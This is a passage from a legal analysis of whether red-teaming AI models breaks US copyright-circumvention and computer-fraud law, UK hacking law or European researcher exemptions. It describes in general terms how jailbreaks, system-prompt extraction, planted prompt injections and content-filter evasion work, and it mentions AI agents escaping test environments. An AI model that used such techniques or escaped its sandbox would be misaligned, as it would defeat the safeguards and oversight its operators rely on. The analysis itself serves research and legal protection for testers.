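She also worded her conclusions cautiously, writing that the conduct "does not appear to implicate section 1201" and limiting this to the techniques and evidence in the record. She found that section 1201 does not cover people who open new accounts to evade a ban, but said this did not mean she approved of them.

### Techniques that could still be circumvention

Hacking a login system carries the clearest risk of being circumvention. The risk is less clear for extracting a system prompt, the one technique on which the Register and NTIA disagreed. Companies often train a model not to reveal its system prompt, and NTIA considered using a jailbreak to obtain it circumvention. The case for that view is stronger here than for most jailbreaks because the tester obtains a particular hidden text, which may itself be copyrighted. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as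 the record described it, was unlikely to be circumvention. A tester who publishes an extracted system prompt therefore has less legal support than one who reports a harmful answer.

Encrypted model weights raise a more serious problem. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves, and a company might encrypt them when it installs a model on a phone, in a car or on a customer's server. The statute expressly defines circumvention to include decrypting an encrypted work, and the decryption key is information that someone must apply to gain access. The Register's reasons for excluding jailbreak prompts would not help a researcher who broke this encryption.

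The researcher could argue that copyright does not protect weights, but the encrypted package may also contain ordinary software, which copyright does protect. If the researcher owned the device and was looking for a security flaw, the existing exemption might apply, provided a court treated the model as a computer program. A researcher looking for bias could not rely on that exemption. The supporters' draft would have suited this work well because it covered lawfully acquired devices, but almost all their evidence was about hosted models.

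### Lawsuits that rely on section 1201

In October 2024, the Register saw no indication that companies hosting AI models had used section 1201 to deter this research. Two months later, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of breaking into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models. The defendants were not researchers, but the complaint includes a claim about getting around content filters.

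Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole customers' API keys and used them to generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group found exposed credentials in public sources. The complaint describes a program called de3u, which gave users a simple screen for requesting images, and a "reverse proxy", an intermediary server that sent their requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached.

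Microsoft brought claims under both the ban on circumventing access controls and the ban on tools for doing so. For each claim, it sought either actual damages or statutory damages for at least 2,500 violations, totaling between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, trademark law and racketeering law, so it could win the case without a ruling on circumvention.

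The claim about stolen keys has to overcome the decisions the Register cited, because a stolen key is still a valid credential. But Microsoft also says the software altered requests so that images went to an address the user chose instead of the customer's. A court might see this as interfering with the access control, something none of the researchers in the Class 4 record had proposed.

The claim about filters conflicts directly with the Register's analysis. Microsoft treats its filtering software as a copyrighted work and says that the defendants got around the filters to gain access to parts of Azure that it would have denied them. This answers the Register's question about which work was involved, but not very convincingly, because someone whose prompt passes a filter receives a picture rather than the filter's code.

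Some of the alleged methods resemble ordinary red teaming. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that de3u tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts and reported when the service rejected one, which helped the group work out how to evade the filters. Testers also use scripts that record which prompts fail and try variations. If a court accepted Microsoft's theory about filters, testers who paid for their own accounts would have reason to worry too.

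These are allegations, and there is no known ruling in the case on whether bypassing a filter is circumvention. A federal judge in Virginia authorised Microsoft to seize a website, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), but such an early order does not settle the question. The four named defendants appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and may never contest the claims.

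A ruling in another dispute somewhat supports the Register's approach. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and circumvention was one of the nine claims (*Opinion and Order*, 2025). Ziff Davis had used robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of their pages. The court held that these files do not effectively control access, because a program can reach the pages without taking any step "other than impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025).

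Terms of service that forbid jailbreaking are a similar request, so the decision helps testers who only ignore those terms. It helps less with bypassing filters, which block some material whether or not the user cooperates. The decision may also make it awkward for OpenAI to sue someone for jailbreaking, because OpenAI benefited from a narrow reading of section 1201 and would have to argue for a broader one.

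### The 2027 round

The tenth rulemaking, now under way, will set the exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) summarises a notice the Office issued on 28 October 2026. The Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption for security research and every other current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces serious opposition and must go through the full process again.

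The Office has sorted the new proposals, together with the one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its summary names only Class 8, on getting past software locks to repair devices, so it is unclear whether any of the others covers AI research. Evidence from supporters is due on 7 December 2026, opposition comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, so any subject missing from the ten classes will probably have to wait for the next round.

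If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters can now cite a company that has claimed section 1201 damages over its content filters. That fills part of the gap in the 2024 evidence, but the case involved stolen keys, so it provides little evidence about the risk to a researcher with a valid account. Evidence about encrypted weights would address the Register's objections more directly, because both the access control and the act of circumvention would be easy to identify.

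### The example tester's first act

A university researcher who jailbreaks a hosted model and opens a new account after a ban probably does not violate section 1201. The jailbreak is a prompt that the system processes in the usual way, and the new account has valid credentials. This holds only while the researcher uses the normal login. Breaking into the login system or decrypting the weights could be circumvention, and extracting the system prompt carries some legal risk.

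If jailbreak prompts are not circumvention, sharing a program that generates them should also be lawful under section 1201, because the ban on tools for defeating access controls uses the same definition of circumvention. If a court accepted Microsoft's theory about filters, the researcher could be liable for the program as well as the prompts. Temporary exemptions cannot protect the researcher from the ban on tools.

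The company can still close the second account or sue for breach of contract. Whether opening that account is unauthorised access is a separate question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

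## When does probing a model become computer fraud in the United States?

Probing a model becomes computer fraud when the tester deliberately damages a computer or enters one, or a closed-off part of one, without permission. Someone who sends hostile prompts from a valid account probably does neither, although no court is known to have ruled on this. The risk rises once the company has told the tester to stay away.

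### The offences and the civil claim

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act began in 1984 as a narrow law against computer trespass, and Congress has since widened it several times. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), examine four of its offences that might cover attacks on language models:

| Provision of section 1030 | What the person must do | Can someone with permission to use the computer commit it? |
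|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information | Yes, by exceeding authorised access |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, information, code or a command, and intentionally cause damage | Yes |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage | No |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss, even without recklessness | No |

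These offences apply to effectively any computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind a hosted model. A person who looks at data without copying it has probably still obtained information.

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. In Pulte Homes (2011), a federal appeals court found that a union had plausibly caused damage by sending a company so many calls and emails that its systems could not handle normal traffic. But courts generally hold that leaking confidential information is not damage. Albert and colleagues suggest that a leak could still violate (a)(5)(C) if the company spent money responding to it. That reading is doubtful because the statute requires damage as well as loss.

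Victims can also sue. Albert and colleagues note that a civil claim based on loss requires a loss of at least $5,000. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. The Supreme Court has indicated that loss means technological harm of the kind hacking causes, so a company embarrassed by a published jailbreak would need to show more than embarrassment. A company that had to investigate a real intrusion could reach $5,000 with a few days of engineers' time.

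*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* points out that the Act has no exemption for research. Good motives do not exempt a tester either, because courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective. A tester who breaks through a login to prove that it is weak still intends to break through it.

### How courts narrowed the offence

For years many courts held that people exceeded authorised access if they used a computer in a way its owner had forbidden. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) recounts how this let website owners bring hacking claims against people who had only broken the terms of service.

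The Supreme Court rejected that approach in Van Buren v. United States in 2021. Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a record in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed authorised access only if they get information from a part of the system that is closed to them, such as a folder or database. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. If a person is allowed into an area, their reason for going in does not matter under this provision.

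The Court did not settle which restrictions make access unauthorized. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that the Court did not say that only technical restrictions count. A company can therefore still argue that a contract puts part of its system off limits, but it cannot turn every rule about use into a rule about access.

Another case, hiQ v. LinkedIn, helps researchers who lack the owner's permission. hiQ collected information from millions of public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's express wishes. Sacharoff explains in the *William & Mary Law Review* that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found in 2019 that this was probably legal under the Act because no password protected the profiles. The court reached the same result in 2022, after Van Buren. The case would help someone testing a chatbot that anyone can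 use without logging in, but most serious testing requires an account.

In the other case, *Sandvig v. Sessions* (later *Sandvig v. Barr*), Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to study employment websites and admitted that their research would break terms of service against false information and fake accounts. They sued before starting, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional if it made their work a crime. In 2020 a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., avoided the constitutional question by ruling that merely breaking a consumer website's terms does not violate the Act. The ruling does not bind other judges, but it fits well with *Van Buren*. It also concerned people whom the websites had not yet told to stop using them.

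### When the owner revokes permission

A specific order to stay away has more force than a general rule in the terms of service. Power Ventures ran a site that brought together people's social-media accounts. Facebook users gave it their login details, but Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent, and that continuing after the letter was unauthorised access.

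Amazon relied on similar facts when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had tried to block the assistant and had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. A trial judge called the question close and granted an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the assistant. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It treated the assistant as a tool, however advanced, and read the Act as covering access by a person. It resolved ambiguity against liability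 because the same words also define a crime. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

The decision does not change the rule about revoked access. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) observes that the court asked who had accessed the site, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. A firm that supplies red-teaming software for customers to run on their own machines can now argue that the customer, not the firm, is accessing the model, but a researcher who sends the prompts cannot make that argument.

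### The Justice Department's promise

Federal prosecutors have promised some of the protection that the statute lacks. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2022), a chapter in its manual for prosecutors, tells them to decline a case if the available evidence shows that the person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The Department took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights, including its conditions on avoiding harm and using the findings primarily for security or safety.

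The promise is better for people who test hosted models than the copyright exemption it came from, because it expressly includes online services and does not require researchers to have acquired the device or obtained the operator's permission. It excludes people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner, but it does not define when a request for a reward becomes extortion.

Other parts of the policy apply whether or not the work is research. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person entered a forbidden one. They may not bring such a charge solely because someone broke the terms of a service open to public registration. The policy gives the example of fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites, which breach a contract but do not end the user's authorisation.

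The Justice Department's charging policy covers only federal criminal charges. States have their own hacking laws, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil claims. The Department's manual states that it creates no enforceable rights, and the Department could withdraw the policy at any time. It has not done so. The manual still carried the May 2022 text in May 2026, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, still cited it as the Department's position that October.

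The research promise probably does not cover AI testing unrelated to security, because its wording is limited to a "security flaw or vulnerability". In 2024, the Department's computer-crime section said that the copyright exemption, which has nearly identical wording, might not cover research on bias. A researcher who studies discriminatory output therefore has to rely on the policy's limits on charging people for violating terms of service, which are useful until the company expressly revokes the researcher's access.

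### Does a prompt enter a forbidden area?

Albert and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both attacks typed directly into a model, including jailbreaks, and instructions planted where the model will read them. They conclude that there is a reasonable but not definitive case that both violate US computer fraud law.

Probing a model is most clearly computer fraud when the attacker has no permission to use it at all, whatever they type. Microsoft, for example, accused people of using stolen keys to reach its image service. For someone with a valid account, it depends on whether the prompt takes them into another "area" of the system.

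Van Buren contains language that supports arguments both for and against treating the extraction of hidden information from a model as computer fraud. In one passage, the Court describes entering an area to which authorisation does not extend. A person who types into the ordinary prompt box does not enter a new area, and Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret. Elsewhere, the Court describes obtaining information located in areas that are off limits. Under that wording, it might be enough for a violation that the model's instructions or filters were meant to keep the information from the user.

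Scholars are similarly divided. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that, after Van Buren, misusing a service one may lawfully access does not violate the Act. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate it. One argument for liability compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form to read or change records. *Ignore Prior Instructions* cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that SQL injection is unauthorised because it defeats the page's intended function and violates norms about how people may get information from a server.

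An ordinary jailbreak is only weakly analogous to an SQL injection. An SQL injection retrieves records that the site keeps from its visitors. When a model explains how to pick a lock after a role-play prompt, it composes an answer, and the user has not necessarily opened a forbidden file or database. A filter shows that the company did not want the model to give that answer, but it is closer to a restriction on use than to a barrier to access. The Justice Department's requirement that code divide the computer into areas also supports this distinction.

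Albert and colleagues also think liability would be wider if a language model were just a powerful database with no separate areas. It is hard to see why, since a user who is allowed into the model's only area has no other area to intrude on.

Companies may still call these prompts hacking. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI said the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, so the remark is better evidence of how a company might describe a tester than of how a court would rule.

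### Hidden data, planted instructions and damage

The case for liability is stronger when a prompt extracts something that already exists, such as the system prompt. Models can also reproduce private passages from their training data, for example when asked to repeat one word forever. On the broader reading of Van Buren, both could count as information from an off-limits area. The narrower reading still favours the tester, who used only the prompt box. Someone who got a model to open another customer's files would be much harder to defend, because user accounts are a standard example of separate areas and the Justice Department says it may charge people who access someone else's account.

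A company can also sue under another law, which avoids the question of whether the person probing its model entered an off-limits area of a computer. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend describes a case filed in June 2025 in which OpenEvidence alleges that Doximity used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's trade secrets.

If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a stranger's AI assistant follows them, the stranger is arguably the person accessing the system, and did not intend to do anything wrong. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that this leaves a gap in the law, since the attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their access. The Perplexity decision may widen the gap by treating an assistant as its user's tool, but a court might distinguish that case because Perplexity's assistant was doing what its user had asked. Red teams can avoid the problem by planting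 the instructions on their own page and having their own assistant read it.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that the damage offence covers insiders and outsiders equally, so it applies even to users with valid accounts. A prompt probably counts as information or a command under the statute, but one bad answer in the tester's own session impairs nothing for anyone else. Albert and colleagues see much more risk in attacks that shut other users out, corrupt what the model tells them or poison its training data. A script that sends thousands of prompts could also slow the service. The prosecutor would have to prove that the tester intended the damage, so an accidental slowdown should not be enough. However, ignoring the company's warnings about the slowdown would make intent easier to prove.

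Publishing a jailbreak is less risky. In 2008, Boston's transit authority argued that students would violate the damage provision by giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The judge said at a hearing that this reading was probably wrong, because the statute lists "information" beside technical terms such as "code" and "command". The parties settled, so there was no written opinion. Albert and colleagues think that a claim based on a plain English prompt would also face a serious First Amendment challenge.

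### The example tester's second account and exploit

The university researcher from the opening example probably does not violate the Act by jailbreaking a hosted model from an ordinary account. The terms of service may forbid it, but breaching them is a matter of contract.

Opening a new account after a ban, the other half of act (a), is the researcher's most legally risky act. The Register thought it was probably not circumvention under copyright law because the new credentials are valid. Under hacking law, the question is whether the person has permission, and valid credentials do not settle that. Power Ventures was found liable even though it had genuine passwords.

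If a researcher opens a second account after the company closes the first, liability depends largely on what the company said. An automated notice that closes one account for breaking the rules does not clearly bar the account holder from the service, particularly if anyone can register. A letter telling the researcher by name to stop using the service almost certainly does, at least in courts that follow the Power Ventures decision. The Justice Department also considers access revoked when the person has received and understood an unambiguous written notice. Using a false name on the second account would help prove that the researcher understood the notice.

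Once a company has clearly revoked a researcher's access, every further prompt may count as access without authorisation, and the offences of reckless damage and of damage with loss could also apply. Federal prosecutors should still decline the case if the work was good-faith security research, but the company could sue if it had suffered enough loss. A researcher studying bias would then have neither the promise about security research nor the protection for people who break only the terms of service. The careful course after receiving a letter that revokes access is to stop and ask for written permission.

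Act (b), having the model write an exploit and running it, is lawful under the Act if the researcher attacks only their own machine. Attacking anyone else's computer requires the owner's consent, even if a model wrote the code. Some hosted models can run code on the company's servers, in a sealed-off space called a sandbox. Permission to use the model would not cover an exploit that broke out of the sandbox, because the exploit would enter another area of the company's computer.

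The researcher should also disconnect the test machine from the internet. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), writing about AI agents that left their test environments, suggests that the offence of reckless damage could apply to a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult if the exploit spread by accident.

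## How have other countries written a defence for security researchers?

Several European countries protect independent security researchers who follow rules about how they work, even if they test a system without its owner's consent. Britain has no such defence. Its government has promised one, but the version it described to industry in 2026 would protect very few people.

### Britain's bans on access and tools

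Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that they lack permission. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove a harmful purpose, and a protective purpose is no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated through a tsunami appeal's website, begun to suspect that it was fake, and typed an address designed to reach folders outside its public pages. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400. According to CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a "golden opportunity" to reform CMA* (2026), Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told MPs in February 2026 that routine investigative steps can still put defenders at legal risk.

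Section 3A, which Parliament added in 2006, bans making, supplying or obtaining an "article", which can be a program or data, intending that someone use it for an offence such as unauthorised access. It also bans supplying an article while believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The second ban is harder for researchers who publish their tools, because they usually expect a few criminals to download them. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. An established commercial scanner meets those criteria more easily than a script a researcher has just posted.

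Some members of Parliament disliked banning hacking tools in this way. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Erroll said the ban left "no defence against being a good guy", but recalled accepting it because there was otherwise no way to act against freely available tools.

### From rejected amendments to a promised bill

Campaigners have sought a change to the UK's Computer Misuse Act since 2020. In January 2025 Lord Holmes and Lord Arbuthnot put forward amendments to a data bill. According to CyberUp Campaign's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), these would have protected people who could prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Lord Vallance, the science minister, rejected the idea. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that he argued poorly controlled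 exemptions could give criminals new loopholes and undermine investigations.

The government changed its position that December. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in his *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* that it was considering a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards.

Members of both houses then tried to speed things up by amending bills before Parliament. In February 2026 a Commons committee considered two proposals for a compulsory review of the Act, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). One defined "ethical vulnerability research" to include unauthorised access, but only if researchers shared their findings solely with the people responsible for the system's security, which would have excluded anyone who meant to publish. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Home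 Office was already reviewing the Act, and that a defence limited to the essential services covered by the bill would be impractical. When another member asked what ethical vulnerability research was, he declined to give a technical definition. The committee added neither clause to the bill.

On 4 March, the House of Lords debated a defence that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister, Lord Katz, said the government was developing a "limited defence" to section 1 and had briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders. One peer had worried about creating a "hacker's charter". Clement-Jones replied that the long-standing demand for the change came from the security industry, not from hackers trying to cover their tracks. He withdrew the amendment after Katz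 promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed.

If the defence applied only to section 1, a researcher could still be charged under section 3, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, or under section 3A for the tools. In a written answer published as Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), Jarvis declined to say whether the defence would cover threat intelligence, which involves studying attackers and their systems. He said that any change must not weaken the police's ability to act against criminals.

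In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a parliamentary session, included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a National Security Bill. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* quotes the government's aim to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". There is no known published text of the defence. In July the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the bill as forthcoming. The bill is easy to confuse with the separate *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026*, introduced on 9 June, which lets ministers designate bodies that carry out hostile activity for foreign powers.

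These reforms could take a long time. The package also includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspected hacker does before there is enough evidence to prosecute. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a senior National Crime Agency official who expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. They could also affect researchers, because a defence to a criminal charge would not necessarily stop the police from seeking a civil order against someone whose testing looked suspicious.

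### What the British defence would cover

The most detailed account of the plan comes from people whom officials had briefed, and who described it to Recorded Future News in May 2026. Ministers may have revised it since. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would have these limits:

- It would apply only to scanning systems that face the internet.
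- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
- They would have to carry out the tests in person and could not direct others to do so.
- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that grants chartered status in the profession.

Officials told the same people that about 300 individuals held the accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the sector's nearly 70,000 workers. The requirement would exclude many academics, hobbyists and bug bounty hunters.

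The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. A list of accredited people makes it harder for an intruder to pose as a researcher after being caught, but Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The other limits would make the work less useful. Companies often want proof that a flaw is real before they spend money on fixing it, and a researcher who stops at the first sign of a flaw cannot provide it. Scanning is also the part of the job that least needs a British defence, because commercial services already do it continuously from abroad.

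The proposal was much narrower than the public-interest defence for hackers that the governing Labour Party had proposed in opposition, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. Some of the people briefed suspected that officials were mainly concerned with the government's own legal exposure. The National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber-defence agency, replied that its activities comply with the law.

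Nobody has explained how the rule about testing in person would apply to AI agents, which can plan and run a security test with little supervision. A researcher who starts a simple scanning program is plainly doing the scanning. But an agent may choose its own targets and methods, so using one looks more like directing a junior colleague, which the proposal would forbid. The American appeals court that treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as its user's tool would probably see the user as the tester, but a British judge would have to interpret different wording. A defence that excluded agents would already be out of date when it took effect. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7, quoted by Computer Weekly, argued that defenders now need "agentic red-teaming" to keep up with attackers.

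### Exemptions that depend on conduct

In Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands, protection depends on what the researcher did and why, and is not limited to accredited people. The preamble to NIS2, a 2022 European Union directive on network security, encourages this approach by calling for member states to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers.

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 added an exemption to the country's cybercrime law, under which some unauthorised access and interception is not punishable when it serves the public interest in cybersecurity. Belgium's rules took effect in February 2023, and a 2024 law restated them with firm deadlines. Dutch prosecutors have followed a published policy on ethical hackers since 2013, alongside guidelines from the national cybersecurity centre. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed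 that week and the draft did not reach parliament. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty.

| Condition | Portugal | Belgium | Netherlands | German draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Solely to find flaws the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them | No intent to defraud or cause harm | A substantial public interest | Intent to find a security gap and tell someone responsible for it |
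| Proportionality | Only what is necessary; no disruption or damage; a list of banned techniques | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | No more than necessary, and no milder method available | Access must be necessary to find the gap |
| Reporting | Immediately, to the owner, anyone responsible for affected personal data, and the national cybersecurity centre | Brief notice to the owner and the national centre within 24 hours, full report within 72; no publication without the centre's consent | Promptly to the owner, who agrees a date for publication with the researcher | To the operator, the manufacturer or the federal security agency; no deadline |
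| Data | Keep it confidential; delete it within 10 days of the repair | No separate deadline for deletion; privacy law applies | Change nothing, and copy no more than the report needs | No separate rule |
| Payment | Nothing beyond normal professional pay | No express ban, but demanding money without a prior agreement suggests bad intent | The owner may offer a reward; the researcher should not demand one | No rule |

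Portugal's list of banned techniques includes flooding a service with traffic, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware. A fixed list gives researchers more certainty than a general proportionality test, but it rules out some realistic attacks even when they would do no harm. Belgium leaves more to judgement about method, but its national centre can delay publication of the findings. Researchers who want to test Belgian police, intelligence or nuclear systems need a written agreement first.

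Two Dutch cases show how the test of proportionality works. In 2012 Henk Krol, a politician, used a password someone had given him to enter a medical laboratory's records, then told the press how weak the security was. The court accepted that exposing the problem served the public, but fined him €750 because he had looked at and printed more patients' records than he needed to prove his point. In 2020 Victor Gevers reported that he had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account, which Twitter and the White House disputed. Dutch prosecutors concluded that he had got in but had met the conditions for responsible disclosure, and did not charge him.

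A policy like the Dutch one leaves the decision to prosecutors, so a researcher cannot be sure of the outcome beforehand. British researchers already have a vaguer version. One told The Record that when he admitted to a senior police officer that he had entered a criminal's network, he was told prosecutors would take the public interest into account. The Dutch policy is better because it is written down, so a researcher can plan a test around its three questions about motive, necessity and milder alternatives.

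The German draft would have gone further by changing the offence itself. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes people who, without authorisation, get past special protection to reach data not intended for them. Under the draft, qualifying research would no longer have counted as unauthorised. A 2021 case shows why researchers wanted this. A customer of a software supplier hired a programmer to solve a database problem. He found a password stored in readable form in the supplier's software, used it, and discovered that it also gave access to other customers' data. After the flaw became public, a court fined him €3,000.

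### When the tool is the offence

An exemption for access helps less if the law still bans the software used to gain it. Article 6(2) of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention therefore states that the ban on tools does not create liability where the purpose is not to commit one of the listed offences, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Article 11 of the United Nations cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, contains almost the same sentence.

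Both clauses protect a company that tests its own network and the consultant it hires. They offer much less protection to an independent researcher in a country that treats uninvited testing as an offence. The EFF raised this objection to the draft United Nations text, but the word "authorised" stayed in. Another article of that convention invites states to recognise the contributions of security researchers, but only to the extent that domestic law permits.

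Germany's section 202c shows how judges can limit such an offence. Since 2007 it has been a crime under this section to prepare unauthorised access or interception by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit those crimes. Three people, including the head of a security company and a university teacher, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the law made their work a crime. In 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because, as it read the law, the three were not at risk. It said the ban covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it with the aim of committing an offence, and not merely because criminals would find it useful. There must also be objective evidence of that aim, such as the program's design or marketing.

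The court also reasoned that people who use real malware in a test do not intend to prepare an offence if their client has agreed to the test. The protection is again firmest for people with permission, although anyone can rely on the court's reading of "purpose".

This is reassuring for a researcher who asks a model to write an exploit and runs it on their own machine, as in act (b) of the opening example. The researcher has authorised the access, and nobody created the program to commit a crime. In Britain too, making the exploit would not breach section 3A unless the researcher intended someone to use it for an offence. Publishing it carries more risk there, because it is an offence to supply an exploit believing that someone is likely to misuse it.

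### Would these rules cover a test of a hosted model?

None of these exemptions mentions AI models, and some tests may not need one. In Germany, section 202a applies only if a person gets past special protection for data. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't open a protected file, so it probably falls outside that section.

British law is less clear. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled that an employee who could open some customers' accounts had no authority to open others. By that reasoning, using a prompt to extract another user's files is an offence. It is uncertain whether sending a forbidden prompt from a valid account is a different "kind" of access, and no British court is known to have decided this. Opening a new account after the company has clearly withdrawn permission,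 the second half of act (a), is much riskier, because the tester knows that the company does not consent.

The planned British defence would not help with either. It would cover scanning, which does not include sending prompts to a chatbot. A tester who had to stop at the first successful jailbreak also could not measure how often a method works. Many testers use one model to generate attacks on another, which may conflict with the requirement to test in person.

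The Portuguese exemption fits AI testing better. It does not depend on the company's consent, so it could protect someone who keeps testing after being banned, which no American statute clearly does. The main difficulty is the word "vulnerability", which European Union law defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Its definition of a cyber threat includes harm to users and other people as well as to computers. A method for making a model write malware or leak data could therefore qualify. A finding that a model rates women's job applications lower than men's probably could not, and neither could most dangerous-capability evaluations, since detailed knowledge of pathogens, for example, is not a weakness in the usual sense.

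Some of Portugal's other conditions fit AI research poorly. The 10-day deadline for deleting data could destroy the outputs that others need to repeat an experiment. Jailbreaks also rarely have a single repair date, because a developer may block one wording and leave many others working. A tester who fine-tunes a model until its safeguards fail has arguably created the flaw, and the exemption doesn't cover flaws the tester created. Belgium's ban on publishing without consent would be a serious obstacle for academics, and its procedure covers only systems located in Belgium, which probably hosts few of the servers that run large models.

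The Dutch approach is the most adaptable. The policy was written for reports of security flaws, but a prosecutor could ask the same questions about public interest and necessity in a case about bias or dangerous advice. The German draft was also fairly broad. It covered security gaps and any "other security risk" of a computer system, though bias would have been hard to fit in.

A researcher in Portugal or the Netherlands who tests an American company's model may also be subject to American law. The Dutch prosecutors' decision about Gevers did not bind American prosecutors.

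## How do laws on illegal sexual imagery treat people who test for it?

In Britain and the United States, a tester who asks an AI model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gets it has probably committed the same offence as anyone else who does so. A British law passed in 2026 lets ministers authorise some organisations to run such tests, but none is known to have been authorised. American federal law has no exemption for testing.

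### Why a successful test can be a crime

Under hacking law, the owner's permission solves most of a tester's legal problems, but a company's permission cannot make it legal to create illegal images with its model. The company's own staff therefore need an exemption as much as outsiders do. Running the test on the researcher's own machine doesn't help either, because making the image is illegal there too.

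British law also covers images in which no real child appears. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made with computer graphics or in any other way. This definition covers most realistic AI images.

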